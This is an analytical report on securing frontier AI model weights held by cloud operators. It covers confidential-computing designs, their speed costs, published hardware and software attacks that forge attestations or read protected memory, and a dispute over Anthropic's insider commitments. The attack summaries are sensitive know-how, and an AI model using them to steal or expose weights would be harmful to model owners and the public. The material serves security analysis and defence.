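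An accelerator without its own TEE can only be connected to a TEE on the CPU. One way is to use the CPU's hardware features or the hypervisor to reserve the accelerator for the TEE and block other programs from using it. A simpler way is to treat the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE, but then any flaw in the virtual machine's operating system puts the weights at risk. Both methods send the weights from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach "is not airtight" and that the accelerator still needs memory encryption, isolation and a way to disable debugging.

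| Arrangement | Where the weights become readable | What the owner has to trust besides its own key service and the audited loader |
|---|---|---|
| TEE on the accelerator only | Accelerator | Accelerator maker |
| TEEs on the CPU and the accelerator | Both | CPU maker, accelerator maker and other software in the CPU's TEE |
| Accelerator reserved for a TEE on the CPU | Both, and the link between them | CPU maker, accelerator maker, any hypervisor that enforces the reservation and the operator's physical security |
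| Whole virtual machine as the TEE | Both, and the link between them | All of the above and the virtual machine's operating system |

Anthropic has been working on a version of bridging because not all accelerators fully support confidential computing. Its paper *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* outlines a design in which most of the serving software stays outside the trusted part, so engineers can change it often without putting the weights at risk. A small loader runs in a separate virtual machine and appears to the rest of the system as a "virtual accelerator". It accepts only programs signed by a build server, which signs only code that several engineers have reviewed.

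For now, Anthropic would rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the physical data centre. The design should help against an attacker who breaks into Anthropic's serving software, but an operator could still reach the weights by altering its hypervisor. Anthropic called the work an early sketch and urged chip designers to build confidential computing into accelerators, so that Anthropic would need to trust less of the surrounding system.

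### What accelerators offer in late 2026

The largest models need many accelerators, so the links between chips need protecting too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left those links out of their paper and treated the accelerator as a single device. Nvidia has since extended its protection to the links.

When several Hopper GPUs serve one protected virtual machine, the system encrypts data moving between the GPUs and the CPU but not data moving from one GPU to another, according to Nvidia's release notes. Eight H200s, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, have just enough memory to hold a one-terabyte model. During inference, the links between them mostly carry intermediate results, but software may also move weights across them when it loads or rearranges the model. Someone with physical access to the server might be able to intercept this unencrypted data.

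Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, has hardware for encrypting the NVLink connections between GPUs, and Nvidia lists confidential computing across up to eight GPUs for its B200 and B300 systems. The feature became available after the chips did. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one user found that the NVLink connections disappeared when confidential computing was on, and a reply promised support in a later release. A user later reported that eight-GPU B200 systems were working with confidential computing on.

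The newest generation, Vera Rubin, extends the TEE to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia says it encrypts the connections between GPUs, between CPUs and GPUs, and to other devices. Each GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of memory, so the rack can have almost 21 terabytes, enough for a model with several trillion parameters at two bytes each. The new Vera CPU itself supports confidential computing, which Nvidia's comparison lists as unavailable on the earlier Grace CPU. An undated Nvidia product page describes the platform's chips as in full production, but an owner cannot infer from this how many protected racks it can rent.

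Google protects its own accelerators, called TPUs, differently. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a "hardened TPU platform", available from the sixth generation of TPU, with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". The accompanying CPUs use AMD's TEEs, and machines attest to one another before exchanging data. Google says nobody can log in to the TPU machines to run arbitrary commands. But the system exists to protect users' data, and Google is both the model owner and the operator. The machines check one another against Google's internal reference values, so these checks would give another company little assurance that its weights were hidden from Google.

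Amazon's accelerators did not appear to offer on-chip confidential computing when elsiejang1 looked in November 2025. Amazon's Nitro System does provide isolation and attestation on the host, so some form of bridging looks like the natural choice. Amazon says Nitro gives its staff no access to customers' data. An owner who distrusts individual Amazon employees might accept that arrangement, but it does little for one who distrusts the company, because Amazon designs both Nitro and the accelerators.

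Independent checking of attestations can reduce this dependence. Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that customers of Google Cloud's Confidential Space could have Intel check the attestation before their keys are released. The service also supports Hopper GPUs, while protected machines with one type of Blackwell GPU were still in preview in June 2026. The AI company Cohere uses the same Intel checking service for its encrypted model hosting, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. Intel is independent of Google, but it is still vouching for its own chips.

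The most prominent use of these techniques in another company's data centres is Apple's. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of its AI services would run on Google Cloud, the first time Apple had extended Private Cloud Compute beyond its own sites. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), the machines combine Intel's TEEs, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple and Google also developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it.

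Apple keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, and software that could expose users' data must pass checks based on hardware from at least two independent vendors, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*. A thief with one vendor's signing key would still need to defeat another vendor's check. The project's stated purpose is to protect users' data, but a model owner could use much the same arrangement for weights if it could persuade its operators to support it. InfoQ (2026) described Apple's rollout as a preview that was expanding over the summer.

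### Flaws in the parts and mistakes in the building

Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate risks that a builder introduces from systemic risks, which come with the components and remain even if the builder makes no mistakes. For example, a processor might leak protected data through its timing or its use of shared memory. A flaw in the hypervisor might let an attacker forge attestations, and a flaw in the accelerator might let an attacker turn its debugging tools back on. Someone could also tamper with the hardware before it reaches the data centre, or find a weakness in the encryption.

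The builder can install security updates quickly but depends on the manufacturers to produce them. For SL5, RAND recommends that owners employ a team to look for unknown flaws in these components. A systemic flaw in a widely used chip is one source of the shared risk q in the custodian calculation.

Mistakes by the system's builder can expose the weights even when the TEE works as designed. If the key service accepts a TEE in debug mode, an attacker can request the key and then watch the program decrypt the weights. A bug in how the loader reads its input might let an attacker run code inside the TEE. A compromised build server could insert a back door into the approved program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 demonstration in which researchers found that tools for building SGX enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted web connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced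 them.

Old versions of the loader are another danger. If the owner replaces a flawed loader but leaves the old version's measurements on the approved list, an attacker who controls a machine can start the old loader, pass attestation without forging anything, receive the key and then exploit the known flaw. The owner has to remove the old version from every key service that accepts it, which is easier to get wrong when each operator has a separate key service.

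Schambach and colleagues describe a less obvious gap in systems that use Kubernetes, a common program for managing software across many machines. A Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine as its most powerful user. The TEE blocks attacks from outside the virtual machine, but this administrator enters through a legitimate management channel. EnclaveX therefore releases keys to the measured application rather than to the whole virtual machine, and disables the tools that would let an administrator copy the application's memory.

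AES-GCM, a widely used encryption method, can safely encrypt only about 69 gigabytes in one operation, so the owner of a one-terabyte file of weights would have to split it into at least 15 pieces. The owner also has reason to keep the encrypted file away from thieves, who could store it until they obtained the key or found a way to break the encryption. This threat is smaller for weights than for secrets that stay valuable for decades.

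The owner can catch many of its own mistakes by reviewing the system's security and hiring people to attack it. A shared loader reduces this work, since one review covers every operator that uses it. However, any mistake the review misses adds to q.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

An owner whose weights are held by several operators has to state its conditions for releasing the key in a form that each operator's systems can use. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released a draft open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the standard is also meant for customers who want to run a company's closed model on their own machines.

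The manifest is a signed file that travels with the encrypted weights. It identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements and the hardware evidence required to decrypt them. The model's builder and the party that runs the key-release service both sign it, as OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The service must be set up in advance to accept only the correct manifest. Otherwise an attacker could write a more permissive one, sign it with their own keys and submit it with the request.

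Key release works much as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. The manifest adds a common format for the conditions, agreed by both parties, and a way to withdraw permission later. The TEE must renew its authorisation at set intervals or stop serving the model and delete the key. With a one-day interval, for example, an owner that ended an operator's contract could expect the model to stop within a day, provided the software in the TEE followed the rules. Withdrawing permission can't recover weights that someone has already copied.

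The public demonstration tests much less than this. It runs the key service and a simulated model server as one ordinary Python program, with synthetic attestations, a placeholder key, and no real weights or TEE. In Siddique's example, the service released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The suite of 91 tests also uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic checks on GPUs. Passing it shows that the code applies the rules as written, but does not show that the hardware provides any protection.

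Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Those runs would be better evidence that key release works on real equipment, but this is the company's own account, and the runs were not attempts to break the system. Siddique acknowledges that the Python code cannot by itself prove that a server has wiped the key from memory. He also notes that an approved program with a function for exporting the weights could still export them.

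Like every system based on attestation, the manifest also offers no defence against an attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key.

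## Laboratory tests of confidential computing: its cost and its failures

Most AI inference still runs without confidential computing, and *CloakLM* attributes this partly to the delay it adds. That reason is getting weaker, because the newest measurements show a performance loss of only a few per cent on well-configured machines. It is less certain that the protection holds, because researchers have broken it repeatedly since 2025, in one case with a device built from $159 worth of parts.

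### What the protection costs in speed

*CloakLM* estimates that confidential computing added a delay of roughly 10% to 20% on earlier hardware, citing studies from 2024 and 2025, one of which tested Nvidia's H100. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who both work at a company called Confidential.ai, measured its effect on performance on the next generation in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

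The tests used one server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Each model ran with the CPU and GPU protection switched on, then again with it off, and nothing else changed. The differences in speed should therefore show how much the protection slows the models.

| Model and workload | GPUs | Tokens per second, unprotected | Tokens per second, protected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
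| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), long answers | 4 | 2,458 | 2,420 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | 8 | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, short answers | 8 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters), very long prompts | 8 | 195 | 192 | 1.9% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion parameters), standard software | 1 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% |

An owner that needs 1,000 GPUs without protection would need about 1,040 at a loss of 3.6%, but about 1,640 at a loss of 38.9%. The owner might accept about 40 extra GPUs to protect the weights but would probably reject about 640, especially while computing capacity is scarce.

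The GPUs did arithmetic almost as fast with protection on, and nearly all the slowdown came from communication. Each command from the CPU to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer because it travelled through an encrypted channel. In a test of vLLM, a common program for serving language models, the CPU sent about 185 commands for each round of new tokens. At 12 microseconds each, the delays would add about 2.2 milliseconds per round, close to the measured increase from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds.

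Programmers can avoid most of this delay by using Nvidia's CUDA graphs feature to record the sequence of commands in advance and launch it all at once. In a simplified test, recording the whole sequence cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. Real serving programs usually record it in pieces, so they gain less.

The CPU also has to copy each new token back from the GPU. Serving programs normally do this while the GPU starts on the next token. In protected mode, the standard version of SGLang, another serving program, made the GPU wait for the copy to finish, which caused the 38.9% loss. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread so the two jobs could overlap again. With this and related changes, a model with 72 billion parameters lost less than 1% at every load they tried, although the loss was still 6.5% for one combination of long prompts and long answers.

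Encrypting traffic between GPUs slowed those links by 10% to 18%, and software cannot remove this slowdown. The encryption causes the most delay while the GPUs process the prompt together, so the delay per token is smaller when the answer is long. Using fewer GPUs also reduces the slowdown. On four GPUs instead of eight, MiniMax-M2.7 lost about half as much speed to encryption and still produced 94% as many tokens per second. Encryption slowed training, in which GPUs exchange more data, by 10% to 13%.

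All these models fit in one server. A larger model may need several, and in protected mode Nvidia's GPUs cannot send data directly to GPUs in other machines, so the data takes a slower route through the CPUs. *CloakLM* adds that the hardware's encryption does not cover the network between racks. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the delay from routing data through the CPUs or how long attestation takes when a machine starts. The slowdown for a model spread over many servers is therefore unknown. A Vera Rubin rack could avoid much of the problem by keeping a model inside one protected group of 72 GPUs.

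Loading the weights onto the GPUs also takes about fifteen times as long. This makes little difference to a service that runs for weeks, but it could matter to an operator that has to start new machines quickly.

### Attacks through the memory bus

The benchmark measured speed but did not test the protection. Other researchers have tested it, often by attacking the server's main memory. One tool for such attacks is an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and can record or interfere with the encrypted traffic.

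In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built an interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and a soldering iron. An earlier estimate for such a set-up was about $170,000. The attack, disclosed in October 2025, works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system.

Their device exploits the fact that the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore see when a value recurs and infer secrets from the pattern without breaking the encryption. By watching an Intel server sign a single attestation, the researchers recovered the key that the machine uses to sign its attestations. The server was fully up to date and passed Intel's checks.

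Intel's older chips for personal computers resisted such attacks because they encrypted data differently on every write (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). Intel dropped this feature from its server chips so that they could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix existing processors with an update, so Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to keep working for the foreseeable future.

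The researchers' result on AMD's processors was weaker. They extracted a signing key from ordinary encryption software running inside a protected virtual machine, which shows that secrets inside an AMD TEE can leak. They did not obtain AMD's attestation keys, so the result does not by itself let anyone forge AMD's attestations.

Two other attacks from 2025 worked on the older DDR4 memory. WireTap, by several of the same researchers, also used a recording device that cost under $1,000 to extract an attestation key from Intel's SGX. Battering RAM, which DDR5 blocks, used a device costing about $50 to make two memory addresses lead to the same place, so the attacker could reach protected data through the wrong address.

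*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a different attack that works on DDR5. An interposer makes the memory discard chosen writes without the processor detecting it, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot check its age. The interposer's parts cost $159, someone can install it in minutes, and the researchers have published the designs.

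On Intel's TDX, the researchers used DDRop to read a protected virtual machine's memory and then restored what they had changed, so the victim showed no sign of tampering. They also gave a malicious virtual machine the measurements of a trusted one, and Intel's own software then signed them. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), no earlier interposer attack had altered protected data on an up-to-date TDX system. TDX has an optional mode with stronger integrity checks, which would have prevented the researchers from reading the victim's memory but not from forging the measurements.

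### Why forged attestations matter most

Forged attestation is the most serious of these results for a model owner. The operator already stores the encrypted weights and lacks only the key, which the owner's key service gives to any machine with a convincing attestation. An operator that could forge one would start an ordinary, unprotected server, present the approved measurements, and receive the key. It could then decrypt the whole file at once, without extracting any weights from a running chip.

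The check on the GPU might not stop this. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's check while running GPU programs, including an interface to a language model, without any TEE, by presenting a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer. Normally, trusted software on the CPU ties the GPU's report to the same machine, but the owner can't rely on that link if the CPU's attestation is false.

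Nobody has publicly demonstrated this attack against a leading AI company's key service, and such a service may make further checks. It could accept only processors on a list of known machines, which would stop a thief from using a key taken from a server bought second-hand. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain services are introducing such lists, along with checks that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre. But the list would do little to stop the operator, because the operator's own machines are on it. The owner's log would show one extra key release, which could easily be mistaken for a server restart.

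RAND's condition that the key must never leave the TEE would not be enough on current processors, although it would remove the key service as a target. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private programs inside SGX. They read one machine's private key from its protected memory and used it to obtain the network's shared master key, without forging any attestation. A key for model weights kept in that kind of memory would probably face the same danger, though they did not test one.

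### The vendors' reply that physical attacks are out of scope

Intel and AMD do not count these results as failures of their products, because their threat model, the list of attacks a design is meant to resist, excludes attacks on the memory bus. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, defends this position. It explains that the company that owns the hardware usually runs the hypervisor too, and that the design trusts this company as the physical host but not as the operator of the hypervisor. On this view, the interposer attacks confirm that the vendors chose the right threat model.

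That position has some merit, because a flaw in a hypervisor may let one person reach thousands of servers from another country, whereas an interposer requires someone to open a particular server and leave a device inside it. *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres resist such attacks better.

Confidential computing could greatly reduce the risk from insiders even if it stops only staff with remote access. Suppose an operator has 1,000 administrators who can reach the servers remotely and 50 technicians who can physically open them, and each person has a one in 10,000 chance per year of stealing the weights or letting someone else in. Without confidential computing, the annual risk is about 10%. If it shut out the administrators completely, the risk would fall to 0.5%.

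But this only works for an owner that trusts the operator as a company and worries about some of its employees or about hackers. An owner that wants to keep the weights from the operator gets much less protection, because the operator controls both the hypervisor and the building and can send a technician to the rack at any time. It makes little sense to trust the operator to secure the building but not to run the hypervisor if the same management is responsible for both.

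DDRop weakens the line further because the attacker needs only one short visit and can do the rest through software. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several people who might make that visit, including technicians and contractors with access to the racks. Someone could also fit the device while the server was being delivered, or a government could compel the operator to allow it. That government could presumably demand help with the software too.

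TEE.fail and DDRop both require physical access to the server and control of its software, so dividing these between organisations would make the attacks harder. In Amazon's AI Factories, the customer controls the building and AWS runs the machines. A dishonest customer would also have to get past AWS's controls, and a dishonest AWS employee would have to get into the customer's building. Such sites are therefore somewhat safer against interposers than they first appear, unless physical access gives the customer a way into the software.

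*TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation formally endorse the machines it looks after, so that an attestation includes evidence of who is guarding the hardware as well as which program is running. If the operator endorses its own machines, the owner of the weights still has to trust the operator, so the endorsement would have to come from someone with an independent reason to inspect the building.

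### Attacks that need no physical access

The argument about physical access does not apply to three attacks published in 2026, which broke AMD's protection using software alone. Confidential computing is supposed to withstand a malicious operator who controls the software.

*Mior* (2026) describes an attack on the start-up of AMD's SEV-SNP. A security processor inside the chip prepares a table that records which memory belongs to which virtual machine. The attacker reroutes this processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The start-up checks then pass even though the protections are missing from the server's real memory. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change the memory of protected virtual machines, or forge valid attestations. For an owner of weights, this is as bad as DDRop on Intel's hardware, and it doesn't require physical access to the data centre.

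Skyfall only reads data. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can recover what a protected virtual machine has left in the cache, the small, fast memory where a processor keeps recently used data. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) draws the same distinction between the two attacks. Such a leak could expose a decryption key far more easily than a terabyte of weights, because the key is tiny.

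The longest-lasting damage may come from the attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), which extracts the secret that AMD's EPYC Milan processors use to derive their attestation keys. These keys depend on the version of the chip's internal software, so that the owner of model weights can refuse machines that lack the latest security fixes. Someone with the secret could produce the key for any version, making a vulnerable machine look up to date. An update cannot replace the secret because it is built into the chip. Owners can protect themselves by refusing to use Milan processors, which date from 2021.

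| Attack | What it broke | Access needed | Cost of device | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical and software | Under $1,000 | Theft of an attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical and software | About $50 | Access to protected data |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical and software | Under $1,000 | Theft of an Intel attestation key |
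| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | One short visit, then software | $159 | Forged attestation on TDX |
| Milan key extraction | AMD EPYC Milan | Software | None | Theft of the secret behind attestation keys |
| Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | None | Forged attestation and access to memory |
| Skyfall | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | None | Leaks from protected virtual machines |

Manufacturers can often fix software-only flaws with updates, so it is important for the owner's key service to reject old versions promptly. Until an update arrives, these flaws add to the shared risk q in the custodian calculation. Intel cannot fix the weakness behind TEE.fail with an update, but an interposer in one server mainly adds to that operator's own p.

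An owner cannot avoid forged attestations simply by switching between Intel and AMD, because the table lists them for both. Requiring proof from two vendors' hardware, as Apple does for its machines at Google, is more promising.

The connection over which a machine presents its attestation may also be flawed. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied a protocol that combines attestation with TLS, the standard method of encrypting internet connections. The team found that an attacker could let a client check a genuine server and then send the client's data to a malicious one. They tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

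The flaw affected Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp and a product from the security company Edgeless Systems. Its effect on key release for weights is less clear. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, only the attested TEE can decrypt the key service's reply, so an attacker who intercepted the reply could not read it. An owner that relied on the connection alone to protect the key would be more exposed.

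### Reading weights out of the GPU

The attacks so far target the CPU and attestation. A thief could also try to take the weights from the accelerators while the model is running. Researchers have shown several ways to do this with small models, but none is yet close to copying a frontier model.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) attacked an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that some cloud companies rent out. They used Rowhammer, which accesses some rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Their program started without special privileges and gained the ability to read all of the GPU's memory, including other users' data. It copied the weights of language models with about 7 billion parameters, taking about a minute and a half for each model's roughly 16 gigabytes. At that rate, a terabyte would take a little over an hour and a half.

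The hardware and hosting of a frontier model would therefore be obstacles to the attack, but its size would not be much of one. The attacker's program has to run on the same GPU as the model, and companies that serve large models usually give them whole machines. Lin and colleagues had also switched off error correction, which detects and repairs flipped bits. They did not demonstrate the attack on data-centre GPUs such as the H100 and B200, which use a different type of memory, HBM, and they list the attack's effect in confidential computing mode as unknown.

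Error correction may be a weaker safeguard than it seemed. Lin and colleagues warned that attackers might defeat it by flipping several bits at once. In September 2026, *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) reported on GPUThor, a newer attack, again on workstation GPUs, that casts doubt on Nvidia's advice to rely on error correction. GPUBreach could also take full control of the host computer from the GPU. Attacks such as Mior start from that kind of control, so an outsider might be able to combine GPUBreach with one of them on a machine vulnerable to both.

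In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) tried to work out weights from the electromagnetic signals that a GPU gives off as it calculates. With a probe directly over the chip of a small Nvidia Jetson board, they extracted weights from a two-layer network. They also recorded the signals from a gaming GPU a metre away, through glass, while it ran a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters. They could narrow down the value of an individual weight, but this took 2 million recordings and assumed that they already knew the seven weights before it.

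Without that assumption, an attacker might have to test up to 2^44 (about 18 trillion) possibilities for each weight. The attacker could use the same recordings for many weights but would have to repeat the calculations for each one, and the largest models have a trillion or more. Horvath and colleagues write that extracting a full model "remains a challenging problem", and that metal shielding would block the distant signal. The method is a more realistic threat to a company that adapts a public model by changing a small share of its weights, since the thief would need only those. Confidential computing offers no obvious protection against this method, because the chip still has to calculate with the real weights.

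Accounts also differ on whether GPU memory in protected mode holds the weights in encrypted form. Asad and Grunseid say it does. According to *CloakLM*, the hardware blocks unauthorised programs but leaves the weights unencrypted, because decrypting them every time the GPU used them would be too slow. The *CloakLM* account seems safer to plan for, since it draws on a separate study of how Nvidia's protection works. If it is right, someone who could probe the memory directly would find the weights unencrypted. Probing it should be harder than fitting an interposer, because HBM sits in the same package as the GPU and has no slot for one.

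*CloakLM* offers a defence for this situation. Serving programs normally place a model's weights in long, orderly blocks, which helps a thief make sense of a raw copy of the memory. CloakLM scatters the weights across memory and changes the order in which they load, while the serving program keeps a map of their locations. It can also fill the link between the CPU and the GPU with meaningless traffic to slow copying.

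The defence's developers tested it on Nvidia L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Without it, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from copied memory in about eight hours. With it, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. The extra traffic raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. Occasional reshuffling had no measurable effect on inference speed.

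These are useful results for a defence that needs no new hardware, but they don't show that scattered weights are safe. Eight hours is very little for a state attacker, who could spend months on a stolen copy. The developers rebuilt models by trying different orderings of the pieces, and a more patient thief might find patterns in the numbers that show which pieces belong together. In *GPUBreach*, simple statistics for each layer were enough to distinguish families of models, but not to reorder a scrambled model.

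CloakLM's protection also depends on the host's operating system and hypervisor being trustworthy, so an operator that controls the hypervisor could find the map. Its developers aim only to make theft harder. CloakLM therefore suits an owner that fears other tenants or someone tapping the hardware, but it does little against a determined operator.

### The cryptography underneath

All of these designs also depend on standard cryptographic methods. *AMD SEV-SNP* says that AMD's protection relies on AES to encrypt memory, SHA-384 to measure software and ECDSA to sign attestations. A practical break of the signature method would let someone forge an attestation without touching a server or finding a flaw in a chip. An owner can change the methods that protect its own stored files and connections, but must wait for the chip makers to change how their hardware signs attestations.

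## What AI companies promise about weights on commercial clouds

An AI company that keeps its weights on commercial clouds despite the laboratory attacks relies partly on promises. The cloud operators tell the company what their staff cannot do, and the company tells the public which thieves it can stop. The most detailed public dispute about such promises concerns Anthropic. In late 2025, its critics and employees argued over whether it had promised to protect Claude's weights from the companies that host the model.

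### Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is voluntary and ties the company's precautions to what its models can do. Until 2026 it was built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards distinct from RAND's similarly numbered security levels. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

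The version of 14 May 2025 covered hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and could build new attacks from previously unknown software flaws.

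Anthropic narrowed its promise about employees in a footnote. The footnote defined a "basic" insider as someone without access to systems that process weights, and a "sophisticated" insider as someone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. Anthropic promised strong controls only against basic insiders, so the standard did not cover the people best placed to take the weights. Before that day, according to Anthropic (2026), the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

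Anthropic justified the change in its changelog by arguing that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) than through theft. It concluded that the few employees capable of theft made little difference to the risk. This reasoning holds if a thief keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer, but it is much weaker if the thief publishes them, because a single theft would then give everyone an unguarded model.

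Anthropic first applied the standard later that month, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls, including early limits on outgoing data and a rule that a second person must approve any employee's access to weights. Partners that host the models must have equivalent controls, among them role-based access, audit logs, penetration testing and protection against insiders. The report doesn't name the partners or explain how Anthropic checked them.

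The report treats attacks on cloud providers as a possible route to the weights, but its examples of physical attacks are office break-ins, surveillance devices planted in offices, and coercion of employees. It does not discuss someone opening a server in an operator's data centre. That person could copy the weights onto a disk and carry it out, which a limit on outgoing network traffic would not prevent.

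Outside auditors had certified Anthropic's security programme under several common standards, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, and had reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls. The policy also called for a yearly outside review of whether Anthropic was following it, but the review was to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had documented how an operator's sites met the standard without checking whether the sites actually met it.

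### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025) that Anthropic was probably breaking this policy. He starts from the list of covered attackers, which includes corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

All three companies offer Claude in many of their cloud regions, so Habryka infers that the weights are in a large number of ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's own spies would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Anthropic could not rely on cameras or entry logs, because the operator could alter the logs or lie about which server was where. A competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. On this argument, Anthropic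 probably cannot keep its promise to stop such an attacker.

Habryka also checked whether one of the exceptions might apply. The theft would not be state-sponsored, and a team with physical access would not need unknown software flaws. The exception for about ten highly capable groups did not seem to fit either. He thought that if Amazon and Google were capable enough to be included, too many other organisations would be too.

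Some of these steps are better supported than others. Anthropic confirmed in its February 2026 risk report that it offered its best models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. But a platform can accept a request in one region and run the model in another, so availability in many regions is only indirect evidence of where the weights are. Habryka based his claim about physical extraction mainly on the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, reasoning that Anthropic would be unlikely to have asked for such protections if its operators already had them. The attacks on server memory described earlier support his general point, although nobody has publicly used one to copy a frontier model from a working data centre.

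Habryka complained that Anthropic's practice did not match its written promise, but he did not call its hosting reckless. In a more tentative postscript, he suggested that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than the other two companies', so hosting Claude there might also expose the weights to ordinary outside attackers.

### Who counts as an insider

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this meant no operator could extract the weights, even with support from its top executives. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

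Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also said the policy did not cover the theft that Habryka described. He read "insider" as including people at partner companies, and cited the definition used by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which is not limited to an organisation's own employees. He thought the category made sense because people with authorised access are hard to defend against wherever they work, and because Anthropic has its own reasons to keep the number of such people small.

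Habryka replied that everyone he had asked outside Anthropic took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own people. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and he expected Anthropic's own staff to outnumber those who did.

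The two men were counting different people. The footnote refers to people with access to "systems that process model weights", who could include a data-centre manager with no permission to see the weights. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves and was not sure why the policy used the broader wording. He later said that, as far as he knew, Anthropic was highly protected against partners' employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. He stressed that this was not his decision and that he did not know all the details.

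| Possible thief | Habryka's reading | Karnofsky's first reply | Karnofsky's clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer who can request access to the weights | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Operator's technician who can open the server but has no authorised access to the weights | Covered | Apparently not covered | Covered |
| Operator's executive who orders a theft | Covered | Not covered | Depends on whether the executive has authorised access |

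The clarification brings the dispute back to Habryka's original question. If the promise covers technicians who can open the servers, Anthropic needs protections that would stop those technicians even when their managers are helping them. It cannot answer Habryka by pointing to the definition of an insider.

Habryka's seems the better reading of the text. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", a separate clause deals with partners' environments, and the changelog justifies the exclusion by citing the small number of employees who could steal a model. The best evidence for Karnofsky's reading is that the footnote defines sophisticated insiders by their access and never mentions their employer. RAND's report does not settle the matter, because it gives company employees as an example of insiders, which implies that there are others, but nearly always discusses employees.

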